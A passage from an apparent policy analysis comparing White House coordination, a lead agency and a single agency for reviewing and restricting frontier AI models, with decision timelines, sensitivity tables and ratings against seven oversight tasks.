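| Handoffs before the decision | 5 | 4 | 2, both internal |
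| Decision | Day 39 | Day 30 | Day 19 |
| Who decides | White House officials settle the dispute; the Commerce Secretary signs | Commerce Secretary | Head of the agency |
| Who in government can appeal | Anyone who can get the President's attention | A department head, to the President | Nobody, by formal right |
| What the developer can do | Ask Commerce for a hearing, then go to court | The same | Ask the agency for a hearing, then go to court |
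| What the public sees | The order and Commerce's reasons | The order, the reasons and unclassified objections | The order and the agency's reasons |

The lead agency takes eleven days longer than the single agency because it spends nine days asking other departments for comments and loses two to slower handoffs. White House coordination takes another nine days because nobody has to settle the dispute by a fixed date and the official who can sign the order doesn't run the process.

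Under a single agency, the developer would have to request a hearing from the same agency that had just restricted its model. Congress could fix this by copying the arrangement for workplace safety, in which one agency writes and enforces the rules and a separate commission hears employers' challenges. Freeman and Rossi think the purpose of that arrangement is to keep the two agencies separate.

On day 40 (assumed), a customer gets round the developer's safeguards and uses the model to attack a real water company. If an emergency handoff takes four hours, a meeting of several officials twelve and a decision by one official two (all assumed), the times for restricting the model further are as follows:

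- Under White House coordination, the developer calls CISA, which alerts the White House. The White House consults the NSA and other agencies, holds a meeting and passes the result to Commerce. This takes three handoffs and 24 hours.
- With a lead agency, the developer calls a duty officer at Commerce, who asks the testers for advice and takes it to the secretary. This takes two handoffs and ten hours.
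- With a single agency, the duty officer briefs the head after one handoff, and the restriction takes effect within six hours.

The result for White House coordination is close to what happened with Fable, when about a day passed between Amazon's warning and the order. The assumptions are too rough for the four-hour difference between the other two to matter. In all three cases CISA or the FBI would probably still have to help the water company and look for the attacker.

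The structures differ more in what happens afterwards. Under a single agency, the official who approved the release would also lead the investigation into what went wrong. Under a lead agency, Congress could read the NSA's written objection and ask the secretary why he rejected it. Under White House coordination, the main arguments might have happened in meetings that Congress can't easily investigate.

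### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the day of the decision. All the changes are assumed too.

| Change | White House coordination | Lead agency | Single agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 19 |
| All the officials agree | 29 | 27 | 16 |
| Testing takes 28 days | 53 | 44 | 33 |
| The White House settles disputes in 3 days | 32 | 30 | 19 |
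| The lead agency has no deadline and needs 10 days to settle disputes | 39 | 37 | 19 |
| The NSA keeps its testers and secrets | 39 | 30 | 21 |
| The single agency's divisions behave like separate departments | 39 | 30 | 30 |

All three structures finish within 30 days if the officials agree. But if testing takes 28 days, as in the full evaluations used earlier to estimate CAISI's budget, even the single agency misses that deadline by three days. So for many models, having enough testers would matter more than who runs the process. Khan similarly argues that OpenAI's plan for required testing would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

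The single agency would be faster only if its divisions really merged. If they insisted on commenting on each other's drafts, as separate departments do, it would be no faster than the lead agency. Homeland Security's experience suggests this could easily happen. The NSA would also probably fight to keep its testers. Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major role in deciding how and when companies release frontier models.

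The lead agency has no spare time in the basic case, so if the developer gave testers poor access for even two days, the decision would come after the release date. That is another reason to start the review period only once the testers have full access. A statute could also let Commerce order a short pause when agencies disagree.

These results don't allow for mistakes in testing. Suppose a single agency has one testing team, with a 20 per cent chance of missing the model's hacking skills. If a second team had the same chance and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would miss the skills only 4 per cent of the time. But teams that use similar tests tend to have similar blind spots. If we assume that a shared blind spot makes both teams miss the skills 10 per cent of the time, both would miss them about 11 per cent of the time in total. A second team would still nearly halve the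 risk, but it would need more of the scarce testers. A single agency could run two teams itself, though they would share a boss and a budget.

If the danger were biological instead, a lead agency could bring in experts from the National Institutes of Health without changing the rest of the process. White House coordination could do the same, but only if someone remembered to invite them. A single agency would need its own biologists or would have to borrow them, and borrowing them would bring back some of the handoffs that the merger was meant to remove.

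### The structures against the seven tasks

*NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) recommends judging a division of authority one function at a time, because an arrangement that suits one function may not suit another. The ratings below are judgements and assume that developers must report their models and that each structure has the emergency power from the invented case.

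| Task | White House coordination | Lead agency | Single agency | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know what is being built | Partial: reports may reach one agency but not another | Strong | Strong | All three become weak if reporting is voluntary and companies stop cooperating |
| Test | Partial: two teams, but they may duplicate work | Strong: two teams compare results | Partial: one team with one set of blind spots | A second team would make the single agency strong; too few testers would weaken all three |
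| Set standards | Weak: nobody has the final word | Partial: takes time to hear other agencies | Strong | The lead agency becomes weak if others can veto its standards |
| Decide on release or restriction | Weak when agencies disagree | Strong | Strong | Without a deadline, the lead agency becomes partial |
| Respond to incidents | Partial: about a day | Strong | Strong | All three become weak at night and weekends without duty officers |
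| Share information | Partial: depends on goodwill | Strong if the statute requires it | Strong internally, partial with other agencies | The single agency becomes weaker if the NSA stays outside |
| Answer to Congress, the courts and the public | Weak: reasons may stay in the White House | Strong: one official signs and objections are on record | Partial: responsibility is clear but disagreements stay hidden | A duty to publish staff objections would make the single agency strong |

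The table doesn't show how hard each arrangement would be to set up. A President can change White House coordination in a day. A lead agency would need a statute, but most staff could stay where they are. A single agency would also need Congress to move people, money and secret information, and the committees that oversee the existing agencies would have reasons to resist. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered merging the securities and futures regulators, which oversee closely related products, but kept them separate.
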